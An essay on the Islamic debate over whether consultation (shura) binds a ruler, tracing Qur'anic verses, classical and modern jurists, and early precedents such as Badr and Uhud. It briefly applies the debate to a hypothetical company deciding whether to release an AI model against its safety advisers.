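# Binding or advisory consultation (shura) and decisions about powerful AI

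## What is shura, and what exactly is in dispute?

Shura is the Arabic word for consultation. In Islamic thought it is the principle that whoever is in charge of a shared matter should ask others for advice before deciding. The Qur'an commends the practice in one verse and commands it in another, and Muslims have appealed to it in arguments about marriages, court judgments, wars and the government of states. Hardly anyone in this literature denies that consulting is good, but writers disagree about whether a ruler must consult, and whether a ruler who has consulted must follow the advice.

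Shura refers to the activity of consulting. The historian Patricia Crone (2001) points out in *"Shūrā" as an Elective Institution* that the early sources have no term for the body that does the consulting, and that *majlis al-shura*, or shura council, is modern usage. The word in an old chronicle therefore doesn't mean a parliament with members and a quorum.

### The two verses

In Quran 3:159, God speaks to the Prophet Muhammad after a battle in which some of his followers had abandoned their positions. God tells him to pardon them and to "take counsel with them in all matters of public concern", and then, "when thou hast decided upon a course of action, place thy trust in God". The Arabic verb for "decided" is singular, referring to the Prophet alone, and defenders of a ruler's discretion rely heavily on that. This English translation is the one the Moroccan jurist Ahmad al-Raysuni (2011)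 uses in *Al-Shura*, a book-length case for reviving consultation and making its results binding. It is fairly free, since the Arabic has only "in the matter" and "of public concern" is the translator's reading.

Verse 42:38 is part of a list of the believers' qualities and contains no command. It states that they "conduct their affairs by mutual consultation", between mentions of their prayer and their giving. The Arabic phrase has no verb. It literally reads something like "their affair, consultation among them", so translators have to add connecting words. The English translation Sahih International adds "determined by" in brackets.

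That addition matters because if consultation determines the affair, the advice is binding, but if consultation is only part of how believers conduct their affairs, someone may still have the final say. Syed Abul A'la Maududi, the twentieth-century Islamist thinker, takes the stronger reading in his commentary *Tafheem-ul-Quran*. He argues that God describes people who run their affairs by consultation, which is more than being consulted about them, so whatever a consensus or a majority decides must be carried out. Crone is much less sure. She finds the meaning unclear both in the verse and in the commentators, and suggests that 3:159 describes a man in authority consulting his subordinates, while 42:38 perhaps describes peers who share power. If she is right about the peers, 42:38 is weaker evidence for either side, because a group of equals has no superior who might overrule it.

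### What counts as evidence

Because the verses are so brief, the argument soon turns to other authorities. Al-Raysuni reproduces an old report that roughly shows how those authorities rank. It describes how Abu Bakr and Umar, the first two caliphs (rulers who succeeded the Prophet), judged cases. Abu Bakr looked in the Qur'an, then in the Sunna, the recorded example of the Prophet. If he found nothing, he gathered the leading people and ruled as they agreed. Umar did the same, except that he checked Abu Bakr's rulings before calling anyone together. Later scholars treat the practice of the Companions, the Muslims who knew the Prophet, as precedent in much the same way if they trust the report, though collectors sometimes disagreed about how reliable a report was. Qur'an commentators explain what the words mean and jurists derive rulings from them, though many scholars did both. A single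 jurist's opinion binds nobody else, but agreement among all qualified scholars counts for far more, which may be why writers on shura claim it so readily. The commentator Ibn Atiyyah declared it beyond dispute that a ruler who fails to consult people of knowledge and piety must be dismissed. A later Tunisian jurist, Ibn Arafah, replied that nobody else had held that view.

### Four questions that writers run together

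The dispute over shura involves four questions: whether a decision-maker must consult at all, whether he must then follow the advice, whom he must ask, and which matters are open to consultation. A position on one doesn't settle the others, and much of the confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer another.

The duty to consult is a duty to ask for advice. Al-Raysuni thinks it plainly applies to governors, presidents and others in public authority. He argues that if God required consultation of a prophet, who needed advice less than anyone, lesser leaders can hardly be exempt. He acknowledges that some scholars read the command to the Prophet as a recommendation, but says consultation would still be mandatory for everyone else. The early jurist al-Jassas also derived a duty from 42:38, although the verse describes consultation rather than commanding it. He reasoned that because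 the verse places consultation beside faith and prayer, believers must be commanded to practise it. None of these arguments requires a ruler to follow the advice he receives. Even Ibn Atiyyah's severe sentence concerns only the ruler who does not ask, not one who asks, listens and then decides otherwise.

Two technical terms distinguish whether the decision-maker must follow the advice. In advisory consultation (*shura mu'lima*), he hears the advice and then decides freely. In binding consultation (*shura mulzima*), he must carry out what all or most of the advisers agree on, so he cannot override them, meaning decide against most or all of them. Al-Raysuni favours binding consultation but acknowledges that the writings of most early scholars support the advisory view, in which the ruler looks in the discussion for what seems true and well supported but finally relies on his own judgment.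 He reports that more and more contemporary writers consider the advice binding. This is a larger change than the shared word "consultation" suggests, because advisers whose majority settles the matter are making the decision rather than advising in the ordinary sense.

There is also a conditional view, that consultation binds some rulers but not others. *Ijtihad* is independent legal reasoning on a point that no clear text decides, and a *mujtahid* is a scholar qualified to do it. Scholars of legal theory hold that a mujtahid should follow his own reasoning and not copy another mujtahid's. Qahtan al-Duri, a modern writer whom al-Raysuni discusses, applies this to government. Al-Duri says a ruler who is a mujtahid may decide against most of his advisers. A ruler who is not qualified, or who is qualified but has no opinion, should follow the majority when his advisers differ.

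Two academic papers show why that qualification matters. An Arabic study, *Mada ilzam al-shura li'l-hakim al-mujtahid* ("How far consultation binds a ruler who is a mujtahid"), concludes that consultation does not bind such a ruler, who may act on his own estimate of the public interest regardless of how many people support each side. *Consultation (Shura)*, a paper in an Afghan university's journal, observes that the Islamic world no longer has mujtahid rulers and concludes that decisions reached through shura must bind. Someone could accept both conclusions, in which case shura would bind every ruler now in office.

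Scholars differ widely on whom to consult. According to one report, "consult them" in 3:159 meant only two men, Abu Bakr and Umar. The twelfth-century judge Ibn al-Arabi rejected this and said it meant all the Companions. Al-Raysuni agrees, and he makes a good argument from the pronouns. The verse tells the Prophet to consult the same people he is to pardon and pray for, and nobody thinks he was to pardon only two. Al-Raysuni includes women on the same footing as men, citing Ibn Hazm's rule that commands in the masculine plural address both sexes unless a text or a scholarly consensus shows otherwise. The eleventh-century jurist al-Juwayni had written that women have no part in choosing leaders. Al-Raysuni accepts this as a description of al-Juwayni's time but rejects it as law.

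He does allow for consulting fewer people. Once enough people have taken part to serve the purpose, the duty lapses for the rest. If gathering everyone is impossible, some stand in for others, and some subjects are so specialised that only experts have anything useful to contribute. An early Maliki jurist, Ibn Khuwayyiz Mindad, had already divided consultation by subject, with scholars consulted on religion, army commanders on war, community leaders on people's interests, and ministers, writers and officials on the country's development.

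The debate over shura mixes two reasons for consulting people: they will bear the consequences of the decision, or they know something relevant to it. Maududi builds on the first reason. He holds that it is unjust for one man to decide a matter that involves other people's interests, and he requires that all of them, or representatives they trust, have a part in the decision. Muhammad Shafi, a twentieth-century Pakistani mufti, stresses the second reason in his commentary *Ma'arif al-Qur'an*. He relies on a saying of the Prophet that when neither the Qur'an nor the Prophet's guidance covers a case, Muslims should gather the devout (in some versions, the jurists too) and not decide on one person's opinion. The two reasons can lead to consulting different people, since a body chosen for its expertise may include nobody whom the decision could harm.

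Classical jurists called the people at the top of the list "those who loose and bind" (*ahl al-hall wa'l-'aqd*). These leading people had the power to appoint a ruler, advise him and, in some accounts, remove him. The law fixed no procedure for selecting them. Al-Raysuni equates them with today's higher consultative councils and would have the public elect most members, with some specialist posts filled by appointment. Older writers were more interested in character. Ibn al-Azraq listed twelve conditions for an adviser, including freedom from envy, a temper neither too jolly nor too gloomy, and the same social rank as the person asking. Al-Raysuni reduces the conditions to knowledge, integrity and experience. He rejects the one about rank because it would have prevented the Prophet from consulting anyone.

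Scholars generally agree that consultation cannot reopen what a clear text of the Qur'an or the Prophet's own ruling has settled. Maududi, Shafi and al-Raysuni all state this limit. Scholars have disagreed about which other matters are open to consultation. Ibn Hajar, a fifteenth-century authority on the reports about the Prophet, recorded that some extended it to everything without an explicit text, while others confined it to worldly affairs. Ibn Atiyyah thought the Prophet had consulted about matters such as war and delegations, while revelation decided what was permitted and forbidden. Al-Jassas, who lived before both of them, had argued that consultation covers religious as well as worldly matters because the command in 3:159 does not distinguish between them. Ibn al-Arabi restricted the verse to war in one work, but in another he treated the Prophet's consultation about how to call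 people to prayer as proof that Muslims may reason their way to religious rulings.

The obligation to pay zakat, the alms tax, is closed to debate, but al-Raysuni considers how to spend the money a proper subject for consultation, along with the timing and conditions under which other fixed rules apply. He also distinguishes shared from private matters. A person deciding something that affects only himself does well to consult others but is free not to. When a decision benefits or harms everyone, nobody may treat it as his own. His smallest example of a shared decision comes from Qur'an 2:233, which allows parents to wean a child before two years "by mutual consent and counsel", so neither parent can do it alone. That verse requires consent as well as counsel, while 3:159 does not mention consent.

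### Advising a ruler and choosing one

Crone shows that shura, besides meaning advice to someone who already holds power, has a second and more specialised sense. In sources about the first four caliphs and the Umayyad dynasty that followed them, it is normally a procedure in which the participants elect a ruler. When rebels or factions called for "the matter" to be shura, they meant that the ruler should be elected in this way.

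The best-known case is the council of six to which the dying Umar left the choice of his successor. Crone thinks the practice was older and more widespread, and she finds it again in 662 among the Kharijites, a dissident movement, in the Iraqi town of Kufa. The three obvious candidates to lead a revolt met with their supporters present, and each protested that he did not want the command. The supporters said they would be happy with any of the three, and the candidates settled on al-Mustawrid because of his age. The contenders were themselves the electors, not advisers to a superior. On Crone's reading, the purpose was to get rivals to agree among themselves before they fought.

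An election like the one by Umar's council is binding by its nature, since no ruler is yet in place to set the result aside. It therefore does not show by itself that a ruler, once installed, must obey his advisers, and a writer who cites it for that purpose needs a further argument. The two senses of shura are easy to confuse. The fourteenth-century commentator Ibn Kathir, in his *Tafsir*, explains 42:38 by pointing to the Prophet's habit of consulting his Companions about wars, then goes straight on to Umar's council as though it were another example of the same practice.

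### Why the dispute bears on AI

None of these writers discusses AI, so applying their positions to it is an inference. A small number of officials and company executives decide which powerful AI systems to train, release and buy, and their decisions affect people whom nobody consulted. Suppose that in late 2026 a company has finished training a new model. Seven of its nine safety advisers recommend holding it back, but the chief executive wants to release it, meaning to make it available outside the company. If the duty to consult applies to companies at all, which is open to argument, the executive has met it by asking the advisers, provided they are the right people to ask. The release may then proceed on the advisory view but not on the binding view. Anyone who follows Maududi on whom to ask will also object that the nine advisers are all employees, while most of the people exposed to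 the model work elsewhere. No clear text of the Qur'an settles when to release an AI model, so consultation can at least apply to this kind of decision.

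## Did classical jurists require rulers to consult, and to obey the advice?

Classical jurists argued at some length about whether a ruler must ask for advice, but wrote much less about whether he must follow it. Most of what they wrote on the second question leaves the decision with him.

### The duty to ask

The argument that rulers must consult starts from the wording of Qur'an 3:159, where "consult them" is an imperative. Scholars of legal theory normally read a Qur'anic imperative as creating an obligation unless something shows that it doesn't. The Islamic Human Rights Commission (IHRC), a campaigning body in London, relies on this rule in a briefing on shura and democracy. The verse addresses the Prophet, but the Yemeni supreme court judge al-Mahdi (2006) argues in *Consultation in Islamic Law*, as al-Raysuni does, that what bound a prophet binds everyone else all the more. The Malikis,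 who follow one of the four Sunni schools of law, also extend the duty beyond the Prophet. According to the twentieth-century Tunisian scholar Ibn Ashur, they hold that consultation is a binding duty and that legal rulings apply to everyone unless clear evidence restricts them.

Verse 42:38 has no imperative, so showing that it makes consultation obligatory takes further argument. Al-Jassas argued that it does because the verse mentions consultation alongside faith and prayer. Al-Mahdi repeats that argument and adds one from Arabic rhetoric. He reports that specialists in rhetoric count twenty-eight ways of expressing a binding command, and that they consider a command phrased as praise stronger than a plain one. But the same passage also praises believers who forgive when they are angry, which weakens al-Jassas's argument, since it would be odd to call such forgiveness a legal duty on the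 same level as prayer.

Al-Shafi'i (d. 820), the founder of another of the four schools, is the best-known holder of the other view. *Autorité et consultation en Islam* (Dupret 1995) includes a French translation of the commentary on 3:159 by Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210). Al-Razi accepts that an imperative on its face creates an obligation, but reports that al-Shafi'i took this one as a recommendation and compared it to the Prophet's instruction that a father ask his virgin daughter before marrying her off. In al-Shafi'i's law, the marriage was valid even if the father hadn't asked. Asking was better because it put her at ease, and al-Shafi'i thought the command to consult the Companions worked the same way.

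Some earlier authorities explained why God commanded the Prophet to consult. Al-Mahdi quotes a report that al-Hasan al-Basri and al-Dahhak, who both died in the eighth century, said God wanted to teach the merit of consulting and have the community follow the Prophet's example, not that the Prophet needed anyone's opinion. Sufyan ibn Uyaynah, whom al-Raysuni quotes, added that people would then not think it demeaning to ask for advice. These explanations fit either view of the command, because following the Prophet's example could be a duty or only a good habit.

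Al-Raysuni replies that consulting would still be mandatory for everyone else. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the Prophet was excused because he already knew the answer, but it is weaker against al-Shafi'i, whose analogy doesn't involve revelation. The father in the analogy is an ordinary man who may well be wrong about the suitor, and consulting is still only recommended for him.

Al-Shafi'i was stricter about judges. The eleventh-century jurist Ibn Abd al-Barr, again quoted by al-Raysuni, reports him saying that nobody may issue verdicts unless he is well informed and consults others on points unclear to him. So a jurist could read the verse as a recommendation and still require an official to consult others on hard cases.

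### Must a ruler who never consults lose his office?

Ibn Atiyyah, a twelfth-century Andalusian judge, held the strictest view of this duty. He called consultation one of the foundations of the law and one of its firmest rulings, and claimed that nobody disagrees about removing a ruler who neglects it. Al-Qurtubi (d. 1273) copied the statement into his Qur'an commentary, as al-Mahdi shows in *Consultation in Islamic Law*, and Abu Hayyan did the same in the following century. Its appearance in three famous commentaries therefore does not show that it was the common view.

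Jurists disagreed about whether failing to consult was a ground for removing a ruler. Ibn Arafah (d. 1401) argued that it was not, and denied that anyone but the opposing view's proponent held that it was. According to al-Raysuni, he compared a ruler who fails to consult with one who is *fasiq*, meaning that his conduct falls below the law's standard of righteousness. Scholars had ruled that even a fasiq ruler need not lose his office. Ibn Arafah reasoned that failing to consult is less serious, so it cannot be a ground for removal either.

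Ibn Arafah wrote about 250 years after Ibn Atiyyah, so his own dissent can't show what scholars thought in Ibn Atiyyah's day. The earlier evidence against Ibn Atiyyah is stronger. If al-Razi reports him correctly, al-Shafi'i had denied more than 300 years before Ibn Atiyyah that the verse creates any duty to consult. If the law only recommends consultation, it makes little sense to depose a ruler for neglecting it.

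Al-Mawardi's list of the caliph's duties also casts doubt on Ibn Atiyyah's claim that a caliph who neglects consultation loses his office. Al-Mawardi (d. 1058), a Shafi'i jurist, set out a theory of government at a time when regional strongmen were challenging the caliphs in Baghdad. Sonn's *Political Authority in Classical Islamic Thought* reproduces his list of ten duties in English. The caliph must protect the religion, carry out judgments, defend the territory, enforce the legal penalties, man the frontier forts and wage holy war. He must also collect the alms and the booty, pay salaries from the treasury neither early nor late, appoint trustworthy men and supervise affairs in person. Consultation is not on the list. The closest duty is the one about appointments, and al-Mawardi follows it with a warning against relying on others too much, because "even the trustworthy may betray". The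 omission doesn't show that he denied a duty to consult, but since he included details such as when to pay salaries, one would expect him to mention a duty whose neglect removes a caliph from office. In the twentieth century, by contrast, Rashid Rida called consultation the most important of the ruler's duties.

Al-Mawardi's caliph has limited power, however. Sonn points out that none of the ten duties gives him legislative or judicial authority. In the classical theory, the law limits the ruler, and legal scholars determine what the law is. A jurist who held this view might see less need to give advisers a vote, since the ruler already couldn't decide the questions the jurist cared most about.

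Ibn Ashur defended Ibn Atiyyah. He thought Ibn Arafah's comparison failed because a fasiq ruler harms only himself, while one who won't consult endangers the interests of the whole community. This is a fair point about a ruler who drinks in private, but it is much less convincing about one who takes bribes or seizes property, since those sins also harm other people. And a ruler who consults nobody may still govern tolerably well for years. Ibn Ashur's argument that Ibn Atiyyah was right also doesn't show that everybody agreed with him. The duty itself had serious support, but the claim that nobody disagreed is false on the record.

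Ibn Atiyyah's sentence also doesn't specify who would remove the ruler. The obvious candidates are those who loose and bind, since they appointed him. But al-Raysuni complains that scholars mostly limited this group's role to choosing the ruler and gave only cursory attention to how it should check him afterwards.

### "When you are resolved"

The argument from grammar rests on the singular verb in 3:159, *azamta*, "you have resolved". Muhammad Shafi, the Pakistani mufti, argues that the verse would have used the plural *azamtum* if God had meant the Companions to share in the final decision. He concludes that deciding and enforcing are the leader's prerogative once the consultation is over. The order of the clauses seems to support his reading, because consulting comes first and resolving is a separate act. Al-Bukhari, the ninth-century collector of reports about the Prophet, also read the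 verse as placing consultation before resolve.

The singular verb at the end of the verse is weaker evidence than it looks. The whole verse addresses the Prophet, and the verbs for pardoning, praying and consulting are singular too. A plural at the end would have changed the addressee, so the verb may be singular only because God was speaking to the Prophet.

The verse also doesn't specify whether the leader resolves on his own plan or on what his advisers have agreed. Al-Bukhari's example is the battle of Uhud. The Prophet had put on his armour to march out, as his Companions wished, and he refused to reopen the question when they had second thoughts. His resolve came after he had accepted their advice. On this reading, the clause means that a leader should consult while the matter is open and then stop wavering, which is sensible whether he or his advisers have the final say.

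Al-Raysuni contrasts the plural in 42:38 with the singular in 3:159. He argues that "their affair" belongs to all of them, so the decision is shared from beginning to end and nobody in the group may make it without the group's consent. His argument depends on how much can be inferred from a phrase with no verb, and Crone doubts that the phrase's meaning is clear.

His other reply concerns the Prophet's rank. God protected the Prophet from disobedience and sent him revelation, so he was within his rights whether or not he followed advice. On this view, even if the verse leaves the last word to him, later rulers can't claim the same freedom. But those who use this reply also want the verse's command to "consult them" to apply to every ruler, so they have to explain why later rulers inherit the command but not the discretion. Al-Raysuni argues that the discretion rested on prophethood, which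 ended with Muhammad, while everyone else needs advice more. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on a theory about why the Prophet had discretion that isn't in the wording of 3:159.

The verb form shows, at most, that one person takes the final step. It doesn't show whether he may take that step against the advice of the people he has just consulted.

### Advice that could make no difference

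Some scholars held that the Prophet needed no advice, and that God told him to consult his Companions only to honour them and to comfort them after their mistakes led to defeat at Uhud. The tenth-century jurist al-Jassas objected that asking people for advice neither comforts nor honours them if they know it can have no effect. He concluded that the consultation must have been genuine, and that it concerned matters God had left to the Prophet's judgment.

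Al-Jassas makes a good argument that the advice must at least be capable of changing the outcome. A leader who has already made up his mind and asks only for appearance's sake has therefore not done what the verse commands.

It doesn't follow that the advice must prevail, because an adviser can feel honoured that the leader listened seriously and might have changed course, even if he did not. Al-Jassas's own description of the procedure confirms that he did not treat the advice as binding. In the passage that al-Raysuni quotes, the Prophet gathers opinions on worldly affairs and adopts the course that seems most reasonable and convincing. Al-Jassas reads 42:38 in much the same way, as teaching that people should adopt the view with the most evidence in its favour. One adviser with a good argument could therefore outweigh nine with a poor one. Outsiders can hardly check whether a ruler meets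 this standard. A ruler who overrides his advisers every time may never have listened, or he may have listened each time and been unconvinced.

Some scholars described consultations that could not change the decision. Al-Tartushi, an Andalusian who died in 1126, told leaders that they could seek counsel about a plan even when they were determined to carry it out. His example was Abraham, who asked his son for his view on God's command to sacrifice him, although the command allowed no discussion. The judge Ibn Jama'ah cited the same story to show that prophets consulted regularly. Ibn Ashur gave a similar reading of the creation of Adam. He held that when God told the angels he was about to place a new being on the earth, he was honouring and teaching them in the form of a consultation, not seeking their counsel.

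Al-Raysuni admits that the story of Abraham puzzled him for years. He now thinks that Abraham was probably asking how, when or where to carry out the command. But this explains the story by giving the son something he could influence, which is what al-Jassas's argument requires. The case of the angels can't be explained this way. It is a separate question whether God's dealings with angels are a model for a ruler with human advisers, who might resent a consultation they know to be empty.

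### The closest opinion, whoever holds it

Al-Qurtubi gives the clearest account of what someone should do with the advice, in a passage that al-Mahdi reproduces in *Consultation in Islamic Law*. Al-Qurtubi says that consultation rests on differences of opinion. The person who consults examines those differences and looks, if he can, for the opinion nearest to the Qur'an and the Sunna. Al-Qurtubi does not make the number of people who hold each opinion a factor in the choice. When God has guided the person to one of the opinions, he resolves on it and carries it out, trusting in God. Al-Qurtubi treats this as a form of ijtihad, independent legal reasoning, and says it is the most that such reasoning requires.

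In the Qur'an, when the Queen of Sheba receives a letter from Solomon, she tells her nobles that she never makes an important decision unless they are present. They answer that they are strong and ready for war, but that the decision is hers. Al-Raysuni cites the queen's words as evidence that rulers need their advisers' agreement. Al-Qurtubi, whom he quotes, admired the whole exchange, including the nobles' readiness to submit to whatever she thought best.

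Ibn Taymiyyah (d. 1328) is firmer that rulers must consult, and takes a similar view of what they should do with the advice. In a passage from his treatise on government, translated in Abassi (2014), *Founding the principle of consultation in Islam*, he writes that a ruler cannot do without consultation because God commanded his Prophet to consult. He also reports the explanation that God gave this command to comfort the Companions and to set an example for later Muslims in matters without a religious text, such as war. When opinions differ, he holds that the ruler should adopt the one most in harmony with the Qur'an and the Prophet's example.

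The modern labels "binding" and "advisory" don't fit al-Qurtubi and Ibn Taymiyyah very well. Advisory consultation leaves the ruler free to decide once he has listened, but both writers say he should choose the opinion that the texts best support. He should follow a single junior adviser who has the better case, and none of his advisers if the texts better support a view that none of them holds. The ruler is obliged to follow the sources of law, but he also judges whether he has done so. In practice, this is much closer to the advisory view than to the binding one.

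Al-Raysuni objects that the test only helps when the texts clearly support one opinion. When each side sincerely believes its own opinion is the closest to the Qur'an and the Sunna, telling the ruler to follow the truth wherever he finds it does not resolve the disagreement. Al-Raysuni is right, and many public decisions are of this kind, including most that depend on facts about the world. But his objection supports a majority vote only if one also thinks a majority is a better judge than the ruler.

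Classical theory offered a reason, at least on paper, to trust the ruler's judgment. According to Sonn's summary, al-Mawardi required every candidate for the caliphate to be capable of ijtihad, or independent legal reasoning. Someone with this qualification was supposed to follow his own reasoning, so such a ruler should not defer to his advisers simply because they outnumbered him. This argument does not apply to a ruler who never had the qualification.

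### Were the early writers only discussing the Prophet?

Al-Raysuni concedes that most early writings treat advice as non-binding, but he thinks modern readers make too much of this. He observes that when early commentators and jurists discussed whether advice binds, they did so only in relation to the Prophet. Some argued that since the Prophet had no need to consult anyone, he could hardly have had to adopt other people's opinions. That reasoning depends on revelation, so it doesn't support an ordinary ruler who wants to ignore his council. The early consensus, if there was one, may therefore not apply to ordinary rulers.

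This is probably his best historical point, though he overstates it. Al-Qurtubi's account ends with God's command to the Prophet, but its subject is "the one who consults", and the instruction to look for the nearest opinion "if he can" makes little sense for a man who receives revelation. Ibn Taymiyyah was writing about rulers in a book for rulers. Both men discussed ordinary decision-makers, and neither told them to obey the majority. Even where early writers were silent about later rulers, their silence doesn't show that they would have required those rulers to follow the advice they received.

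Unfamiliarity with majorities can't explain the silence either. Al-Raysuni collects many examples of scholars giving weight to numbers. Specialists in reports about the Prophet preferred versions with more narrators. Abu Ishaq al-Shirazi preferred the opinion that most of the Companions had held, and Abu al-Husayn al-Basri thought a majority most likely to be correct. Ibn Arafah, who had dismissed Ibn Atiyyah's rule about removal, argued that ten trustworthy witnesses should outweigh two, although the more common view was that both groups counted equally. Ibn Hazm took the opposite position, writing that a falsehood stays false even if everyone on earth supports it, and that God has not commanded anyone to defer to the majority.

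Al-Raysuni admits that scholars did not apply the majority principle to politics. He takes the examples as proof that the principle originates in Islamic law and is ready to be applied more widely. They can also be read as an argument against applying it more widely, because these jurists knew how to count opinions and did so when weighing evidence, but did not tell rulers to do it.

### After the first caliphs

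These theories had little influence on what rulers actually did. IHRC's briefing says that consultation shrank under the Umayyads, the dynasty that took power in 661. Constant wars called for quick decisions, and the caliph began taking informal advice from a small circle of supporters at court. The rulers kept using the word shura because it made them look legitimate. The briefing also says that the decisions of earlier councils had bound the community without question, but most of the evidence about those councils doesn't support so strong a claim.

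Al-Raysuni puts most of the blame on a failure of organisation. Islamic states built elaborate institutions for almost everything else. Muslim Spain, for example, had a greater, an intermediate and a lesser police, an official who heard complaints of injustice, a city master and a market master. Nobody created a comparable office for consultation on affairs of state. Consultation remained as informal as it had been when the community was small, so it depended on whether a particular ruler chose to ask for advice.

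A few did. When Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz (d. 720), later a caliph, arrived in Medina as governor, he called together ten of its leading jurists. He told them that he did not want to decide any matter without their agreement, or that of someone present on their behalf, and asked them to report any injustice his officials committed. He was promising to follow advice as well as hear it, but the promise was his own, and al-Raysuni attributes such conduct to the piety and good sense of the individual ruler.

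The Almoravids, who ruled Morocco, Muslim Spain and part of West Africa from the later eleventh century until the first half of the twelfth, went further. People called theirs the state of the jurists. According to al-Raysuni, nobody pledged allegiance to a new ruler until he had committed himself to consulting the state's leaders in all his affairs and to following the jurists' instructions in politics as well as religion. This would make both consultation and obedience conditions of office. A historian of Morocco wrote that one Almoravid ruler, Ali ibn Yusuf, decided nothing in his kingdom without first consulting the jurists. Ibn Atiyyah lived under the Almoravids, and al-Raysuni credits their state with nurturing his thought. This may explain why he was so sure that a ruler who failed to consult should be removed, since rulers there took office on a promise to consult.

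Elsewhere even the choice of a ruler stopped being consultative. Some prominent theologians accepted that a pledge from one or two qualified electors was enough to make a caliph, and caliphs commonly left the office to a son or brother. The fourteenth-century writer Lisan al-Din ibn al-Khatib counted forty-eight caliphs and kings who had received pledges of allegiance before puberty. He defended the practice but acknowledged that force had replaced argument in settling the question. A child could not meet al-Mawardi's condition that a caliph be capable of independent legal reasoning, so the main theoretical reason for giving the ruler the final decision did not apply to him. The jurists' theory seems to have contained no remedy for this.

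### The courts

Al-Raysuni treats the courts as the exception to this decline. The courts did not begin as a separate power. As Sonn explains, the Umayyads introduced the office of judge and filled it with political appointees, some of whom also did police and treasury work. By the mid-eighth century, however, many people looked to independent religious scholars to say what the law was. The Abbasids, who overthrew the Umayyads in 750, brought those scholars into their administration.

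Jurists disagreed about whether a judge must consult, much as they did about rulers. Some thought consultation was only recommended. Al-Raysuni is willing to accept this for simple, recurring cases, but says that most jurists required consultation in major and ambiguous ones. Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz listed the habit of consulting the learned among five qualities that a judge must have. The Andalusian judge Abu Mutarraf al-Sha'bi later wrote that a judge must not reach a ruling on his own, and pointed out that the Companions had consulted despite their unrivalled piety.

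Jurists traced the practice back to the early caliphs. According to one report, the third caliph, Uthman, used to hear cases with four Companions beside him. He confirmed whatever decision they supported and told the litigants that these men, not he, had issued the verdict. Their advice was in effect binding. The argument from the singular verb in 3:159 does not account for this possibility, that one man may formally pronounce what others have decided.

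In Muslim Spain and Morocco this became a regular institution. The chief judge nominated jurists qualified to give legal opinions, and the ruler appointed advisers to the law courts from among them. The historian Muhammad Abd al-Wahhab Khallaf, quoted by al-Raysuni, says that no other part of the Islamic world had such a system at the time. Unlike consultation at the ruler's court, it had fixed posts, a required qualification and a regular appointment procedure. Al-Raysuni thinks rulers mainly wanted control of politics, the army and security, and left legislation, education and culture to the scholars. If he is right, that probably helped consultation survive in the law courts, where it limited rulers least.

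Allal al-Fasi, a Moroccan scholar and nationalist leader, considered this system superior to the British jury. A jury's verdict normally binds the judge, but al-Fasi describes the advisers as people whom a judge called on to help him discern the truth, and does not describe the judge as obliged to follow their advice. His comparison is therefore weaker support for binding consultation than it sounds.

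## What do the precedents of the Prophet and the first caliphs show?

The verses leave much open, so both sides also argue from what the Prophet and his first successors did. In some episodes a leader gives way to his followers, in others he refuses, and in at least one the reports disagree about who persuaded whom.

### The age of the accounts

Muhammad died in 632, and the best-known early biographies date from more than a century later. The English edition of Ma'mar ibn Rashid's *The Expeditions* says that Ibn Ishaq, the most famous biographer, died in 768 and his contemporary Ma'mar in 770. An Ottoman historian of literature reported that Ibn Ishaq had compiled his book from older material. The introduction to Ibn Hisham's *Seera* mentions at least one older biography that survives only as a fragment, now in Heidelberg. Al-Raysuni relies on Ibn Hisham, who edited Ibn Ishaq's work and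 died in about 833, for parts of the stories of Badr, Uhud and the Trench.

Ibn Ishaq gave only his preferred version of an event, according to the introduction to the sixth volume of al-Tabari's *History*. Al-Tabari (d. 923) added variants he thought valuable, often copying his sources word for word and naming the people who had passed on each report. Readers can therefore compare versions, but they can't check any of them against a document from the time.

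The exact wording of speeches and the headcounts therefore deserve little trust. The broad course of the battles is better established, partly because the Qur'an alludes to several of them, though it doesn't narrate the consultations. A story can still matter a great deal to the dispute over shura even if nobody can show that it happened as told, because jurists rely on reports they consider well attested.

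### Badr and its prisoners

In 624 the Prophet learned that Quraysh, the leading tribe of Mecca, were preparing to fight the Muslims. He favoured marching out to meet them and asked his Companions for their views. Abu Bakr, Umar and al-Miqdad ibn Amr agreed with him, but all three were Emigrants, Muslims who had left Mecca for Medina. He kept asking for advice until the chiefs of the Supporters, the Muslims of Medina, agreed too. Ibn Ishaq explained that the Supporters were the majority of the Companions, and al-Raysuni concludes that the Prophet would not go into battle without the majority's agreement.

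Perhaps he would not have, but in this account nobody advises him to stay at home, so we can't tell from it what he would have done if most of them had. He also had a practical reason to ask, since most of his men were Supporters and he needed to know whether they would come.

The Muslims won and took prisoners, and the Prophet consulted again. Abu Bakr proposed releasing them for ransom, since they were kinsmen who might accept Islam. Umar wanted to kill them because they were leaders of unbelief. The Prophet preferred Abu Bakr's plan. The next day Umar found the Prophet and Abu Bakr weeping, because God had rebuked the Muslims for taking captives out of desire for "the fleeting gains of this world" (Qur'an 8:67-69).

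This appears to be advisory consultation, since two advisers disagree and the leader chooses between them. But al-Raysuni thinks more people were involved, because the Prophet says he is weeping over what "your companions" had suggested and the rebuke addresses a plural "you". He also cites a report that most of the Companions wanted the ransom. Ibn Ashur likewise thought the Prophet had only adopted the majority's view, so God was not blaming him.

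This is possible, but if most of the Companions did recommend the ransom, then God rebuked most of them, which is a problem for anyone who trusts majorities to be right. Al-Raysuni answers that God rebuked their motive, not the policy, and the same passage does allow the Muslims to enjoy what they had gained. Even so, the Prophet agreed with the side he followed, so the story does not show him giving up his own judgment.

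### Uhud

Quraysh returned the next year to avenge the defeat. The Prophet told his Companions that he thought the Muslims should stay in Medina and fight from inside it. Many disagreed. Hamza, Sa'd ibn Ubada and others argued that the enemy would take staying for cowardice and attack with more confidence. They kept pressing him until he agreed to march.

When they were ready to leave, some of the Companions had second thoughts. They told the Prophet that they had had no right to force him into it and that he could still stay if he wished. He answered that a prophet who has put on his armour must not take it off until he has gone out to battle. He then led out a thousand men. The fighting went well at first but ended in defeat.

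This is probably the best case in the record for supporters of binding consultation. The Prophet adopted his followers' plan over his own on a matter of life and death. *Life of Muhammad*, a biography from the Ahmadi movement, adds that he had seen a vision and took it to mean that staying in Medina was better. It says he did not insist because this interpretation was his own and God had not revealed it. If this account is right, his reasons for preferring the plan he gave up were not only tactical.

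Hasan Huwaydi, a modern opponent of majority rule, draws the opposite lesson. In a 1975 book that al-Raysuni quotes, he treats the defeat as a warning to later Muslims not to go against a view their leader has insisted on, in the mistaken belief that the majority binds him.

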